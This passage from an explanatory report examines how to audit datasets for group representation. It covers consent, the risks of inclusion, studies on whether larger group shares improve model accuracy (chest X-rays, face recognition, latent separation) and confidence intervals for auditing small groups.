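The categories in a dataset can also be insulting. Bergman and colleagues cite research that found racial slurs among ImageNet's labels for images of people. Somebody who counted those images by group would still have recorded the people in them as present.

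This argument is a good reason to let people describe themselves, as the makers of FHIBE did, and to ask members of a group which distinctions matter. It is a weaker reason to stop counting, because every description leaves something out. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a congress meant to represent everyone on earth. Its organisers cannot decide whether a Norwegian secretary should represent secretaries, Norwegian women or all beautiful women, and the only complete congress turns out to be the world itself. Auditors have to choose some attributes, but they can at least explain who chose them and why.

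### When inclusion exposes people

Critics also argue that some groups are better off outside the data, and a 2019 workshop was titled "Please Don't Include Us". Stanford CIS's *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'* quotes Woody Hartzog, a professor of law and computer science, who calls facial recognition "incredibly harmful when it's inaccurate and incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets". Better data reduce the harm from inaccuracy but may increase the oppression. Chasalow and Levy add that companies and governments gain power from collecting data, so a shortage of records from a group gives them a respectable reason to collect more, often from the people least able to refuse.

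People can also use accurate figures to justify worse treatment. In the 1880s American life insurers paid black customers two-thirds of the benefit that white customers got for the same premium, and cited the 1870 census and other data to show that black people died younger. The difference in death rates was unsurprising so soon after slavery. Campaigners replied that death rates could change, and that equal treatment was a right whatever the figures showed. More complete mortality data would not have answered the second objection. From 1884 the campaigners won laws against discrimination in several northern states.

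Whether staying out of a dataset protects people depends on the dataset. When police try to identify someone, a program compares a photograph of that person with a *gallery*, a stored collection of faces such as mug shots. People missing from the gallery cannot come up as a match, but being missing from the program's training data does not protect anyone, because police can still search for that person and the program may make more mistakes on similar faces. A group can be both scarce in the training data and too common in the gallery, and each could increase its members' risk of a false match. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that followed mistaken matches, and most of the people arrested were Black.

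The case for staying out is therefore strongest when a group's absence would prevent a system from being used on its members, and weakest when the system will be used on them anyway. The hospital's patients from group C are in the second situation. If doctors are going to rely on the model, C's absence from the records only makes the model's mistakes harder to find.

### A say over the data

The people in IBM's Diversity in Faces could not refuse in advance, and most could not find out afterwards that they were in it. FHIBE avoided this by obtaining written consent, paying participants and letting them withdraw. That approach costs more per person, and FHIBE has 1,981 people, while Diversity in Faces has nearly one million faces. A test set can be useful at FHIBE's size, but a large face-recognition model needs far more training data, so consent is harder to obtain for training sets, where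 developers most want to save money.

People are also freer to refuse some consent forms than others. The hospital needs about 1,130 more records from C to match the region's population. It could get them by adding a consent form to the paperwork for emergency admissions, which is how most of C's patients arrive. The ratio would rise to 1, and an auditor who checked for signatures would find them. But few people refuse a form while waiting for urgent treatment, so the signatures wouldn't show that patients had chosen freely.

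Individual consent has another limit. Chasalow and Levy point out that data about some people give an organisation power over everyone who resembles them, because it can infer things about people who never took part. If 1,000 people from C agree to share their records, an insurer with access to a model trained on those records could use it to set prices for the rest of C, affecting people who refused as much as those who agreed.

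Some critics therefore want groups to take part in decisions about a system, which raises the problem of representation again. The organisers have to decide whether to draw participants from the whole public or only from the people the system will affect, and whether to match the population's proportions or give extra seats to people who are usually ignored. Resembling a group may not be the best qualification for representing it. A lawyer from outside the group may defend its rights against discrimination better than a member without legal training, though an outsider can also misjudge what the group wants. Chasalow and Levy warn that a company can use a consultation to make a decision look legitimate when the participants had no power to change it. An auditor can test for this by asking what the company changed or abandoned because of what participants said.

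### Whether the system should exist

The last argument is that searching for better data can distract people from asking whether anyone should build the system. In June 2020 IBM told members of Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition and that it opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). Even the most balanced collection of faces would not have answered these objections, because they concern how people use the technology.

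Between 2012 and 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its stores to spot suspected shoplifters. Staff confronted customers because of false matches, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the harm partly to bad photographs and poor training, and partly to Rite Aid's decision to use the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. Better training data could have reduced the number of false matches, but it would not have changed which neighbourhoods the company chose to watch.

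Yet the Rite Aid case is also the best reply to this argument. When federal regulators banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years, they cited higher false-positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. Without measurements for different communities, they would have had a much weaker case. If nobody has test data on a group, its members will struggle to prove that the failures they experience are part of a pattern.

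Many critics of data collection want more of some kinds of data. Chasalow and Levy describe projects that list datasets nobody has collected, such as statistics on police brutality, and efforts by communities to collect such data themselves. These critics mainly object to who decides what to count. Their argument also applies to some cases more than others. Few people in the hospital region would object to a model that helps doctors recognise an illness, so an audit there is unlikely to distract from a campaign to stop the model.

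### Communities as auditors and dataset makers

Participation and measurement can support each other. If the hospital showed its documentation to a panel of C's patients, they might report that doctors often send them home without a test. The auditor could then compare the share of patients tested in each group. The panel would supply questions that nobody could get from the records, and the count would show whether one person's bad experience was common. STANDING Together involved patients earlier, when it drafted its questions for health datasets.

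Outsiders have also helped people check whether a dataset includes them. After IBM declined to publish its list of accounts, Harvey's project put metadata for part of the dataset online with a search tool, so Flickr users could look for their own photographs by username. Finding a photograph does not remove it from the dataset, but the tool gave people information that IBM required them to have before they could opt out.

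A 2026 project gave a community control over a dataset's contents from the start. Ottobock, a German manufacturer of prostheses, worked with Microsoft on a library of images of people with limb loss, because image generators often portray them wrongly. People with limb loss or limb differences review and select the pictures and write their descriptions, according to Microsoft's *Dear AI, here’s how to portray amputees correctly*. One team covers amputations of the hand, forearm or arm, and another covers those from the foot to the thigh. Ottobock's *About Dear AI* adds that the community decided what to leave out. One published example shows a woman climbing a mountain, with a description that mentions her colourful prosthetic knee and its protective cover.

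Ottobock (2026) announced the library's public release on 22 July. Its makers built a new collection instead of auditing an existing one, but they made many of the choices that an auditor would otherwise have to question later, including who belongs in the data and how to describe them. However, Ottobock and Microsoft set up and paid for the project. Only a test of models trained on the library can show whether those models portray amputees more accurately. Any AI company can download the library for free, so the people who chose the images probably have little say over what others build with them.

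## Does a larger share of the data improve results for a group?

Counting the people from each group in a dataset can substitute for testing models only if a larger share of the data improves results for that group. Researchers have checked this by retraining models on different mixes of people, and their results conflict.

Researchers reach conflicting results partly because they measure different things. Adding records from a group can improve a model's results for that group without closing the gap with another group. Researchers also change the data in different ways. Some add records, which makes the dataset larger, while others replace one group's records with another's and keep the size fixed.

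### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, explain why more data closes some gaps and not others. They divide a model's error on each group into three parts:

- *Noise* is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, because the recorded variables do not fully determine the outcome.
- *Bias* is the error that comes from using a kind of model that cannot fit the true pattern in the group.
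- *Variance* is the error that comes from the accident of which records ended up in the training set.

Writing N, B and V for the three parts, the gap between groups 0 and 1 is:

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Suppose the hospital's 30% error rate for group C consists of 10 points of noise, 8 of bias and 12 of variance, while the 5% for group A consists of 4, 0.5 and 0.5. Recruiting more patients from C would reduce the variance, but even an unlimited number would leave C's error rate at 18%, narrowing the gap with A from 25 points to 13. To narrow it further, the hospital would need a more flexible model to reduce the bias, or a new measurement, such as another blood test, to reduce the noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can close the gap without additional information or avoidable errors.

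Nobody can observe the three parts directly, and noise is especially hard to estimate. A developer can instead train on increasing amounts of data and fit a *learning curve* to the results:

error ≈ c × n^(−a) + δ

Here n is the number of records, c describes how high the curve starts, a describes how fast it falls, and δ is the level it cannot fall below, even with more records of the same kind.

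Chen and colleagues tested how more training data affected a model that used Adult, an American income dataset, to predict who earned over $50,000. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the difference between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40%. The curves suggested that a difference of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Part of the cause may lie in managerial jobs, where the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suspect that the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men. If so, recording job types in more detail might help more than adding records.

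Results varied across their other cases. When predicting which of 25,879 intensive-care patients would die in hospital, the model had its lowest error on Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, rather than on white patients, who made up 70.8%. For predicting book ratings from reviews, the curves suggested that adding reviews of books by authors of the less represented sex could close the gap.

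### The best mix in theory

These curves treat each group separately, but a single model can also learn about C from the records of A and B. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add a term for this:

error for group g ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−a) + τ_g² × n^(−b) + δ_g

The number of records from the group is n_g, and the total is n. Adding records from the group shrinks both terms, while adding records from other groups shrinks only the second. As before, δ_g is a floor. The constants σ_g and τ_g set the size of the two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink.

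If the hospital trained a separate model for each group, τ would be zero and only the group's own count would matter. If group made no difference to the prediction, σ would be zero and any mix of groups would do equally well. Most cases probably lie in between. For instance, the risk of illness might rise with blood pressure at the same rate in every group but start from a higher level in C. Everyone's records would then help to estimate the rate, but only C's would help to estimate C's starting level.

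Rolf and colleagues then work out which mix gives the lowest average error over the population when the total number of records is fixed. Let p_g be the group's share of the dataset and q_g its share of the population. Since n does not change, only the first term depends on the mix, and the part of the average error to minimise is:

Σ q_g σ_g² (p_g n)^(−a)

At the best mix, swapping a record from one group for a record from another cannot help, so a little more data from any group must reduce the average error by the same amount. That reduction is proportional to q_g σ_g² / p_g^(a+1). Setting it equal for all groups gives:

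best p_g = (q_g σ_g²)^(1/(a+1)) / Σ (q_h σ_h²)^(1/(a+1))

The sum runs over all the groups h. If the constants are equal and the exponent a is 1, each group's best share is proportional to the square root of its population share. In the hospital region, the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are 0.775, 0.548 and 0.316. Dividing each by their sum, 1.639, gives best shares of 47% for A, 33% for B and 19% for C. These are the same targets that Hadfield and Konya's square-root rule gives for surveys.

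The table shows the part of the error that depends on the mix, in units of σ²/n.

| Mix (A / B / C) | A | B | C | Regional average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing (80 / 18 / 2) | 1.25 | 5.56 | 50.00 | 7.42 |
| Proportional (60 / 30 / 10) | 1.67 | 3.33 | 10.00 | 3.00 |
| Square-root (47 / 33 / 19) | 2.12 | 2.99 | 5.18 | 2.68 |
| Equal (33 / 33 / 33) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Small groups should get a larger share of the data than of the population here, even though the only goal is a low average. When shares are proportional to population, adding a record from C lowers the regional average six times as much as adding one from A, because the model has trained on far fewer records from C. The last three mixes have similar averages but very different results for C, so a developer can choose among them based on fairness without raising the average much.

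The exact shares depend on the assumptions. If σ² were four times as large for C as for the others, C's best share would be 32%. If the exponent were 0.5 instead of 1, the best mix would be 52%, 33% and 16%.

### Fitting the formula to real data

Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on five datasets, each divided into two groups. They varied each group's share of the training data while keeping its total size fixed. In a set of animal and vehicle pictures, average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training data. In a set of skin images, it rose when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20%. Within these limits, the average barely changed, although the results for each group could change considerably.

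The fitted constants varied too. For the pictures, almost nothing mattered except a group's own count. In the skin images, data from older patients improved results for younger ones, but data from younger patients did little for older ones. For income, online-course certificates and book ratings, the total number of records had more influence than the group's own. The exponents on a group's own count ranged from 0.02 to 0.54, well below the 1 in the hospital example.

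The team also tried giving records from the scarcer group more weight during training, which requires no new data. This helped most when one group was almost absent, but it helped less than a better mix of data would have. It also made the book-rating model worse.

Their most practical experiment simulated a developer who collects a small pilot sample, fits the formula and uses it to plan the full dataset. They used 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres to calculate the mix that should minimise the error for the worse-served genre. On average over ten trials, this mix gave better results for that genre than proportional or equal shares, and the overall error was no higher. But the recommended share for a new dataset of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot. The formula helps explain why shares matter, but a developer would be unwise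 to base a recruitment quota on one small sample.

### Sex ratios in chest X-rays

Two earlier studies used the same public collections of chest X-rays, NIH and CheXpert, and reached different conclusions. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to recognise 14 chest diseases. Each NIH training set had 48,568 images, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% came from women, and the team kept the number of cases of each disease equal for men and women. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits.

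Larrazabal and colleagues found that models trained on one sex did worse on the other. Even when the underrepresented sex supplied 25% of the images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Raising its share from 50% to 100% brought no significant gain. The pattern also appeared in the CheXpert dataset and with two other network designs. They concluded that regulators should recommend balance between the sexes in the data.

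In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) suspected that features of the datasets were affecting such results. Some patients had as many as 184 scans, so a few people could dominate the training. Software had extracted the disease labels from doctors' reports, and it could misread "no change from previous" as a healthy result. The team therefore kept one scan per patient, choosing one that showed disease if possible. They trained models on sets with 0%, 50% and 100% women, and always tested them on equal numbers of women and men.

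The share of women in the training data still affected the results, strongly for some diseases, but it did not explain the gaps between men and women. For pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall, models trained and tested on NIH worked better for men even when every training image showed a woman. On CheXpert, models worked better for women. Breast tissue can obscure the lungs, so the team cropped out the lower two-fifths of each image, but the gaps remained.

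They then trained pneumothorax models on each collection and tested every model on both. Large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH, whichever collection the model was trained on. This is strong evidence that something in the NIH images or labels produced the gap, so a hospital that responded by recruiting more women for training would probably have wasted its money.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) suggests a possible cause. Doctors treat pneumothorax by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and models trained on these collections partly learned to look for the drain. They did worse on pneumothorax patients without a drain and on patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. If drains are more common in one sex's images, this could produce a gap between the sexes that is unrelated to how many men and women are in the data. Relying on the drain is also a serious fault in itself, because untreated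 patients have the most to gain from a diagnosis.

### Balanced pictures and faces

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, studied stereotypes instead of error rates. They used two image datasets, COCO (everyday photographs) and imSitu (pictures of people doing things), and trained a model to guess from an image's labels alone whether it showed a man or a woman. On COCO the model was right 67.7% of the time, because objects such as plates appear more often with women. They called this ability to predict gender from the labels *leakage*, and a dataset with no leakage would score 50%.

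Next they measured leakage from the predictions of a model trained on the images and compared it with the leakage expected from an equally accurate model that made its mistakes at random. The excess was 9.9 points for COCO and 20.5 for imSitu, so the models exaggerated the stereotypes in the data. The team then discarded images until every label appeared about equally often with men and with women. Leakage from COCO's labels fell to 53.2%, but the models' excess stayed about the same, at 10.4 points for COCO and 21.6 for imSitu.

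Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled details explain why a stereotype can remain after the labels are balanced. If children often appear in cooking scenes and, across the dataset, appear more often with women than with men, a model may associate women with cooking even when equal numbers of men and women cook. Balancing also cut COCO's training images from 22,826 to 6,156, which made the model considerably less accurate. The experiment provides little evidence on whether more records improve accuracy for a group, but it shows that balancing every recorded label does not necessarily remove a stereotype.

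Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) ran a more direct test using face recognition in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. They trained models on 89 mixes of faces from a dataset that sorts people into four categories: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Every mix had 5,000 people with 18 images each. The models then decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each category for two of the mixes, and the variance across the four categories as a measure of inequality.

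| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each category | 71.68 | 71.70 | 80.68 | 75.25 | 74.83 | 13.53 |
| 30% African, about 23% from each of the others | 73.00 | 71.77 | 79.32 | 75.15 | 74.81 | 8.24 |

The skewed mix was as accurate on average, and its accuracy was more equal across the four groups. But most of the gain in equality came from accuracy rising 1.3 points on African faces and falling 1.4 points on Caucasian ones, and the lowest of the four accuracies rose by less than a tenth of a point. Some of the difference is probably chance, because the variance rose from 10.4 to 12.2 and then fell to 8.2 as the African share went from 27% to 28% and then 30%.

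The best of the four model designs correctly judged 71.8% of Asian pairs after training only on Asian faces, but 76.4% after training only on Caucasian faces and 75.0% after training only on African ones. The framing of the photographs may explain this better than differences between the people. Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame in the training data than in the test pictures, so those images were poorer preparation for the test. An audit that only counted people by category would have missed this problem, because the dataset was perfectly balanced by that measure.

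The team also compared two ways of adding the same number of images for one category. In all but one comparison, adding images of people already in the dataset raised accuracy more than adding new people did. This may be specific to face matching, where a model has to learn how much one person's appearance varies, but it means an audit should state whether a "share" counts people or images.

### Adding records instead of swapping them

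A company that wants to fix a gap between groups is more likely to collect extra data than to discard data. Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023) simulated this in *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, using three face datasets and three model designs. They started with people from one racial category and added people from another in steps.

Every addition of data improved results for every group, including the group that supplied the original data. Adding data from the group with the lowest AUC helped that group most and narrowed the gaps between groups. Adding data from the group with the highest AUC widened the gaps, even when the original training set included nobody from that group. Increasing a group's representation can therefore increase inequality even when it improves results for everyone.

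Which group's data helped most depended on the dataset. In VMER, each group gained most from its own members' data. In the dataset that Gwilliam and colleagues had used, adding African and Caucasian faces improved results on all four groups' test pairs more than adding Asian or Indian faces did. The advantage of adding a group's own data rather than other people's shrank as the starting dataset grew.

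In October 2025, *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* reported gaps in the composition of five face datasets. The researchers then built a new dataset, BalancedFace, that aims for equal shares across 189 combinations of age, race and sex. They trained the same network on BalancedFace and on UTKFace and FairFace, the two best-scoring existing datasets. The table gives the percentage of people in each group whose sex the model classified correctly.

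| Group | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55.0 | 65.0 | 72.1 |
| Black men | 92.5 | 75.8 | 73.5 |
| White women | 83.0 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| White men | 80.1 | 74.7 | 76.0 |

Accuracy rose substantially for Black women, and the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy among the five racial groups of women compared narrowed by more than half. However, accuracy fell for Black men and white women, and dropped slightly overall. For women in their sixties, BalancedFace scored 63.2%, higher than FairFace (57.9%) but lower than UTKFace (68.0%).

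The researchers credit the balance of the data, but differences between the test sets could also explain the result. They split each dataset into its own training, validation and test parts, so each model was apparently tested on different pictures. A model can look fairer because its test set is easier for some groups. Testing all three models on one independent test set would remove this doubt.

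### Eleven mixes for every attribute

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) reports the most systematic experiment so far. It compared many attributes within the same datasets, whereas earlier studies had usually examined one or two. The tasks were to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR), malignant growths in skin images (HAM10000) and toxic language in online comments (Civil Comments).

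For each dataset, the team first trained a model on a random sample, then *fine-tuned* it, or continued its training on further data. For each attribute, they split the data into two groups and built 11 fine-tuning sets of equal size, in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They ran each experiment nine times and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. If a straight line through the 11 results has a slope of 0.10, a group's accuracy is about ten percentage points higher when it supplies all the fine-tuning data than when it supplies none.

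The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table shows some of them, averaged over the two groups in each split, for models in which fine-tuning could change every layer.

| Dataset | Attribute | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.034 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 |
| Chest X-rays | Age, under or over 60 | 0.009 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white | −0.003 |
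| Chest X-rays | Random split | 0.000 |
| Skin images | Collection the image came from | 0.129 |
| Skin images | Place on the body | 0.082 |
| Skin images | Sex | 0.058 |
| Skin images | Random split | −0.010 |
| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation or not | 0.094 |
| Comments | Mentions race or not | 0.037 |
| Comments | Random split | 0.008 |

The random splits show how much of a slope could be due to chance. Sex hardly mattered in the X-rays but clearly did in the skin images, so a finding about an attribute in one dataset can't be assumed to hold in others. The skin dataset was also much smaller, with about 3,200 fine-tuning images compared with 22,000 X-rays. When the team repeated the X-ray experiments with less data, the slopes became slightly steeper.

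A slope describes the whole range from 0% to 100%, but few real decisions cover that range. Raising women's share of the skin images from 30% to 50% would improve their results by about one point. The effect is greater near the ends. The team found that the model's *loss*, a finer-grained measure of error, changed about twice as fast, on average, between 0% and 10% and between 90% and 100% as it did over the full range.

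### Three explanations that work only sometimes

Developers often assume that extra data helps groups that were scarce in the original training data, that the model handles badly, or that have a lopsided mix of positive and negative cases. Alloula and colleagues tested whether any of these traits predicted which groups would benefit.

None of the three did so consistently. In the skin images, all of them had correlations close to zero with the change in loss. X-ray patients with support devices, such as tubes, made up less than a quarter of the data, but a larger share did not improve their results when the experiment changed only the model's last layer.

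The explanations worked in some cases. For the online comments, the model's initial accuracy on a group and the group's mix of toxic and harmless comments both had correlations above 0.9 in absolute value. For the X-rays, initial accuracy had a moderate correlation of 0.52. Developers can reasonably use these rules as a first guess, but not as a substitute for the experiment.

### The latent separation hypothesis

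Alloula and colleagues propose a different predictor. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and its last layer uses the embedding to make a decision. If sick women and sick men have similar embeddings, and so do healthy women and healthy men, then a decision rule learned from men will work for women. If the embeddings differ, the last layer needs examples from both. Their *latent separation hypothesis* is that the further apart two groups are in the model's embeddings, the more their shares of the data matter.

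The distance here is the total variation between the embedding distributions of two groups with the same label. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Total variation is also used to compare a dataset's shares with a reference distribution.

They also prove a limit. Take two models that share the same embeddings but whose last layers come from datasets with different group shares. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for each label, then for either group g:

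|Acc₁(g) − Acc₂(g)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|

Acc₁(g) and Acc₂(g) are the two models' balanced accuracies on the group, and Acc₁ and Acc₂ are their balanced accuracies on everyone. In the proof, the pool of everyone's embeddings for a given label is a mixture of the two groups, so neither group is further than ε from the pool. Replacing each model's accuracy on the group with its accuracy on the pool therefore introduces an error of at most ε per model, or 2ε in total. The remaining difference is the difference between the models' overall accuracies.

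With ε at 0.03 and overall accuracies one point apart, changing the mix could alter a group's accuracy by at most seven points. A small distance guarantees that the groups' shares of the data matter little, but they may also matter little when the distance is large.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice than it looks. The theorem concerns the distance between complete embeddings, but the team estimated a distance for each number in the embedding and averaged them, which tends to understate the full distance. With little data, the estimates are instead too high. In the skin images, even random splits had distances above 0.25, which makes the limit too loose to be useful.

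The evidence for the hypothesis is therefore mainly experimental. In the clearest test, the team coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a model to tell odd numbers from even ones. The model's embeddings separated digits below 5 from higher ones about twice as much as they separated the colours. Accuracy on a range of digits fell sharply when the fine-tuning data lacked that range, but accuracy hardly changed when the data lacked one colour.

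In the three real datasets, attributes with greater separation also had steeper slopes. The correlation persisted when the team fine-tuned the whole model and when they trained models from scratch, with values from 0.33 to 0.93. Each dataset supplied only 5 to 11 attributes, so the individual correlations are imprecise, but their agreement across datasets and training methods is fairly convincing.

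To test for cause and effect, the team trained an X-ray model with a penalty for separating frontal views from side views. Separation fell by about 13%, and the average slope fell from 0.010 to zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the model may have become less sensitive to the mix simply because it had learned less. The team calls this evidence preliminary.

### Radiology foundation models

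Alloula and colleagues then tested the method on a decision developers face when fine-tuning a model. Many hospitals and companies start from a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model trained by someone else, and fine-tune it for one task. The team used two radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images.

The separation between groups, measured before any fine-tuning, was greatest for imaging attributes such as the view and the type of scanner, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. As this predicted, balancing the imaging attributes helped most, raising average group accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. The correlations between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.60 to 0.95.

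Measuring separation takes one pass through the model for each image, which is far less computation than retraining on 11 mixes. But it requires labelled examples from both groups, and it ranks attributes without giving a target share. Alloula and colleagues decline to recommend exact ratios, which they expect would be unreliable. They tested only yes-or-no tasks and splits into two groups, and they swapped records instead of adding them. They also warn that a coarse split can hide a difference, since a model that is insensitive to the shares of white and non-white patients may still be sensitive to the shares of particular ethnic groups. They acknowledge that someone could misuse a finding of "no effect" to avoid paying for data from marginalised groups.

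### When to collect more records

A low share is most worrying when a group is almost absent and the model needs to learn something different about it, as with children in medical imaging datasets. Larrazabal's results, Rolf's curves and Alloula's steeper slopes at shares near zero suggest that the first records added from a group help most. Once a group has a moderate share, the exact share usually matters much less, and the total number of records or their quality may matter more.

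A group's share of the data is a poor guide to its results when the remaining error comes from something else, such as wrong labels, a missing measurement, shortcuts like the chest drains, or a test set that is harder for that group. That may be why changing the mix of groups in the data closed none of the gaps by sex or education in the Lifelines study.

Recent work also supports caution about using a group's share to choose data. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive care, started with 1,000 training records from one source and added 1,000 from another. Picking the source that most increased a group's presence did not help predict whether the group would benefit, and adding all the available data did not always help. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) presents a method that uses the model's training signals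 to calculate which way to shift the shares. In tests on images and text, this improved results more efficiently than enforcing balance, and the best shift was sometimes away from equal shares.

A developer can test this on a particular dataset by adding a group's records in steps. The hospital has 6,400 training records from A, 1,440 from B and 160 from C. It could set aside 160 of A's records, then train on the rest of A and B plus 0, 40, 80 or 160 records from C, training several times at each size with different random draws. As a control, it would add the 160 records set aside from A instead of records from C. It would test every model on the same patients from C.

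If C's error is still falling at 160 records, and adding A's records does not lower it by a similar amount, the hospital should recruit from C. If A's records help as much, it can collect whichever records are cheapest. If C's error is high but has stopped falling, more records of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the hospital should spend the money on checking C's diagnoses, adding a measurement or trying another kind of model.

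The hospital cannot run this experiment properly yet. Its test set has only 40 patients from C, so one additional mistake raises their error rate by 2.5 points. It must collect more test records from C before it can find out whether it needs more training records.

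## Can small or poorly labelled groups be audited reliably?

Auditors often have too few records, unreliable group labels or both for the groups most at risk. An auditor with few records can still detect a severe failure but can seldom rule out a moderate one. Wrong group labels can be a worse problem, because they can make a nearly absent group appear well represented.

### Confidence intervals for small groups

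Suppose a new version of the hospital's model is right for 90% of the test patients in each group: 1,440 of 1,600 in A, 324 of 360 in B and 36 of 40 in C. The score for C is much less reliable than the score for A, because a different random draw of 40 patients could easily have produced two or three more or fewer mistakes.

A *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. If auditors drew many test sets and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy for the group. The simplest formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed accuracy on n records. This formula works badly for small groups. If the model were right for all 40 patients, p(1 − p) would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%, even though 40 correct results can't prove that the model never fails.

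The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. In effect, the auditor goes through every possible true accuracy and keeps those that could plausibly have produced the observed score. The values that remain form the Wilson interval:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )

A 95% interval uses z = 1.96. For C, the centre is 0.865 and the margin is 0.095, so the interval runs from about 77% to 96%. The same formula gives about 86% to 93% for B and 88% to 91% for A. If the model were right for all 40 patients in C, the interval would be 91% to 100%.

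At 77%, the model would make more than twice as many mistakes on C as on A, while at 96% it would make fewer than half as many. The hospital's test data are compatible with either figure.

The false negative rate depends on even fewer people, because only sick patients count towards it. About 24 of C's 40 test patients are sick, compared with 320 in A. If three of the model's four mistakes on C were missed illnesses, its false negative rate would be 12.5%, with an interval from 4% to 31%.

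Halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many records. With 160 test patients from C, a score of 90% would still have an interval from 84% to 94%. That interval accounts only for random sampling error. The real uncertainty would be greater if all of C's test patients came from one clinic, or if several records described the same person.

### Sample sizes in radiology studies

Many published tests of medical AI do not reach this calculation. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) found 545 studies that tested commercial radiology software, 252 products in all, on patients from outside its development data. Of these studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age band or ethnicity, but only 77 also gave the software's performance for those groups. Those 77 studies covered 52 products,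 leaving 200 with no such study.

Recent studies were not significantly more likely to report results by group, and neither manufacturer funding nor authors' ties to the manufacturer made a detectable difference. One researcher searched for studies and collected the data, finishing in November 2024, so the review may have missed some studies.

A similar review, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, looked at 20 products approved in Japan and found no published performance results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of them, although three had published results by make of scanner.

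Walston and colleagues also estimated whether existing studies had enough patients to compare the sexes. They chose software that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays because the World Health Organization recommends a sensitivity of about 90%. Sensitivity is the share of sick people that a test finds, or one minus the false negative rate. They called their formula the Wilson confidence interval equation, but it is a *power calculation*, which gives the number of people needed to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size:

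n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

In a worked example from Walston and colleagues, sensitivity for tuberculosis is 0.95 in one sex and 0.85 in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an audit needs about 140 people with tuberculosis of each sex. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, that means about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. One study from such clinics had 1,232 patients altogether.

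By this standard, 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets (67%) were probably too small. The total number of patients was a poor guide to whether a dataset was large enough. A dataset of 929 people passed because about half of them had tuberculosis, but a dataset of 5,887 people failed because only 0.3% did.

Without results for each group, a reader can still work out how badly a product might serve one. The worst case is that every missed illness falls in the same group:

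lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share

Studies of Lunit Insight CXR, a widely tested chest X-ray product, reported an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients on average. Its sensitivity for women could therefore be as low as 66%. If ethnic groups had the typical shares that Walston and colleagues found, an overall sensitivity of 95% would be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 64% for Asian patients, 49% for Black patients or 26% for Hispanic patients. These figures are lower limits, not estimates, and nothing suggests that the products perform this badly.

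The share in the formula should be the group's share of sick people, but Walston and colleagues use its share of all patients. In the hospital's test set, C makes up 2% of the patients but about 24 of the 416 sick ones, or 5.8%. A model that missed 21 of the 416 would have an overall sensitivity of 95%, but if all 21 were in C, it would have found only three of C's 24 sick patients.

### Intersections and many comparisons

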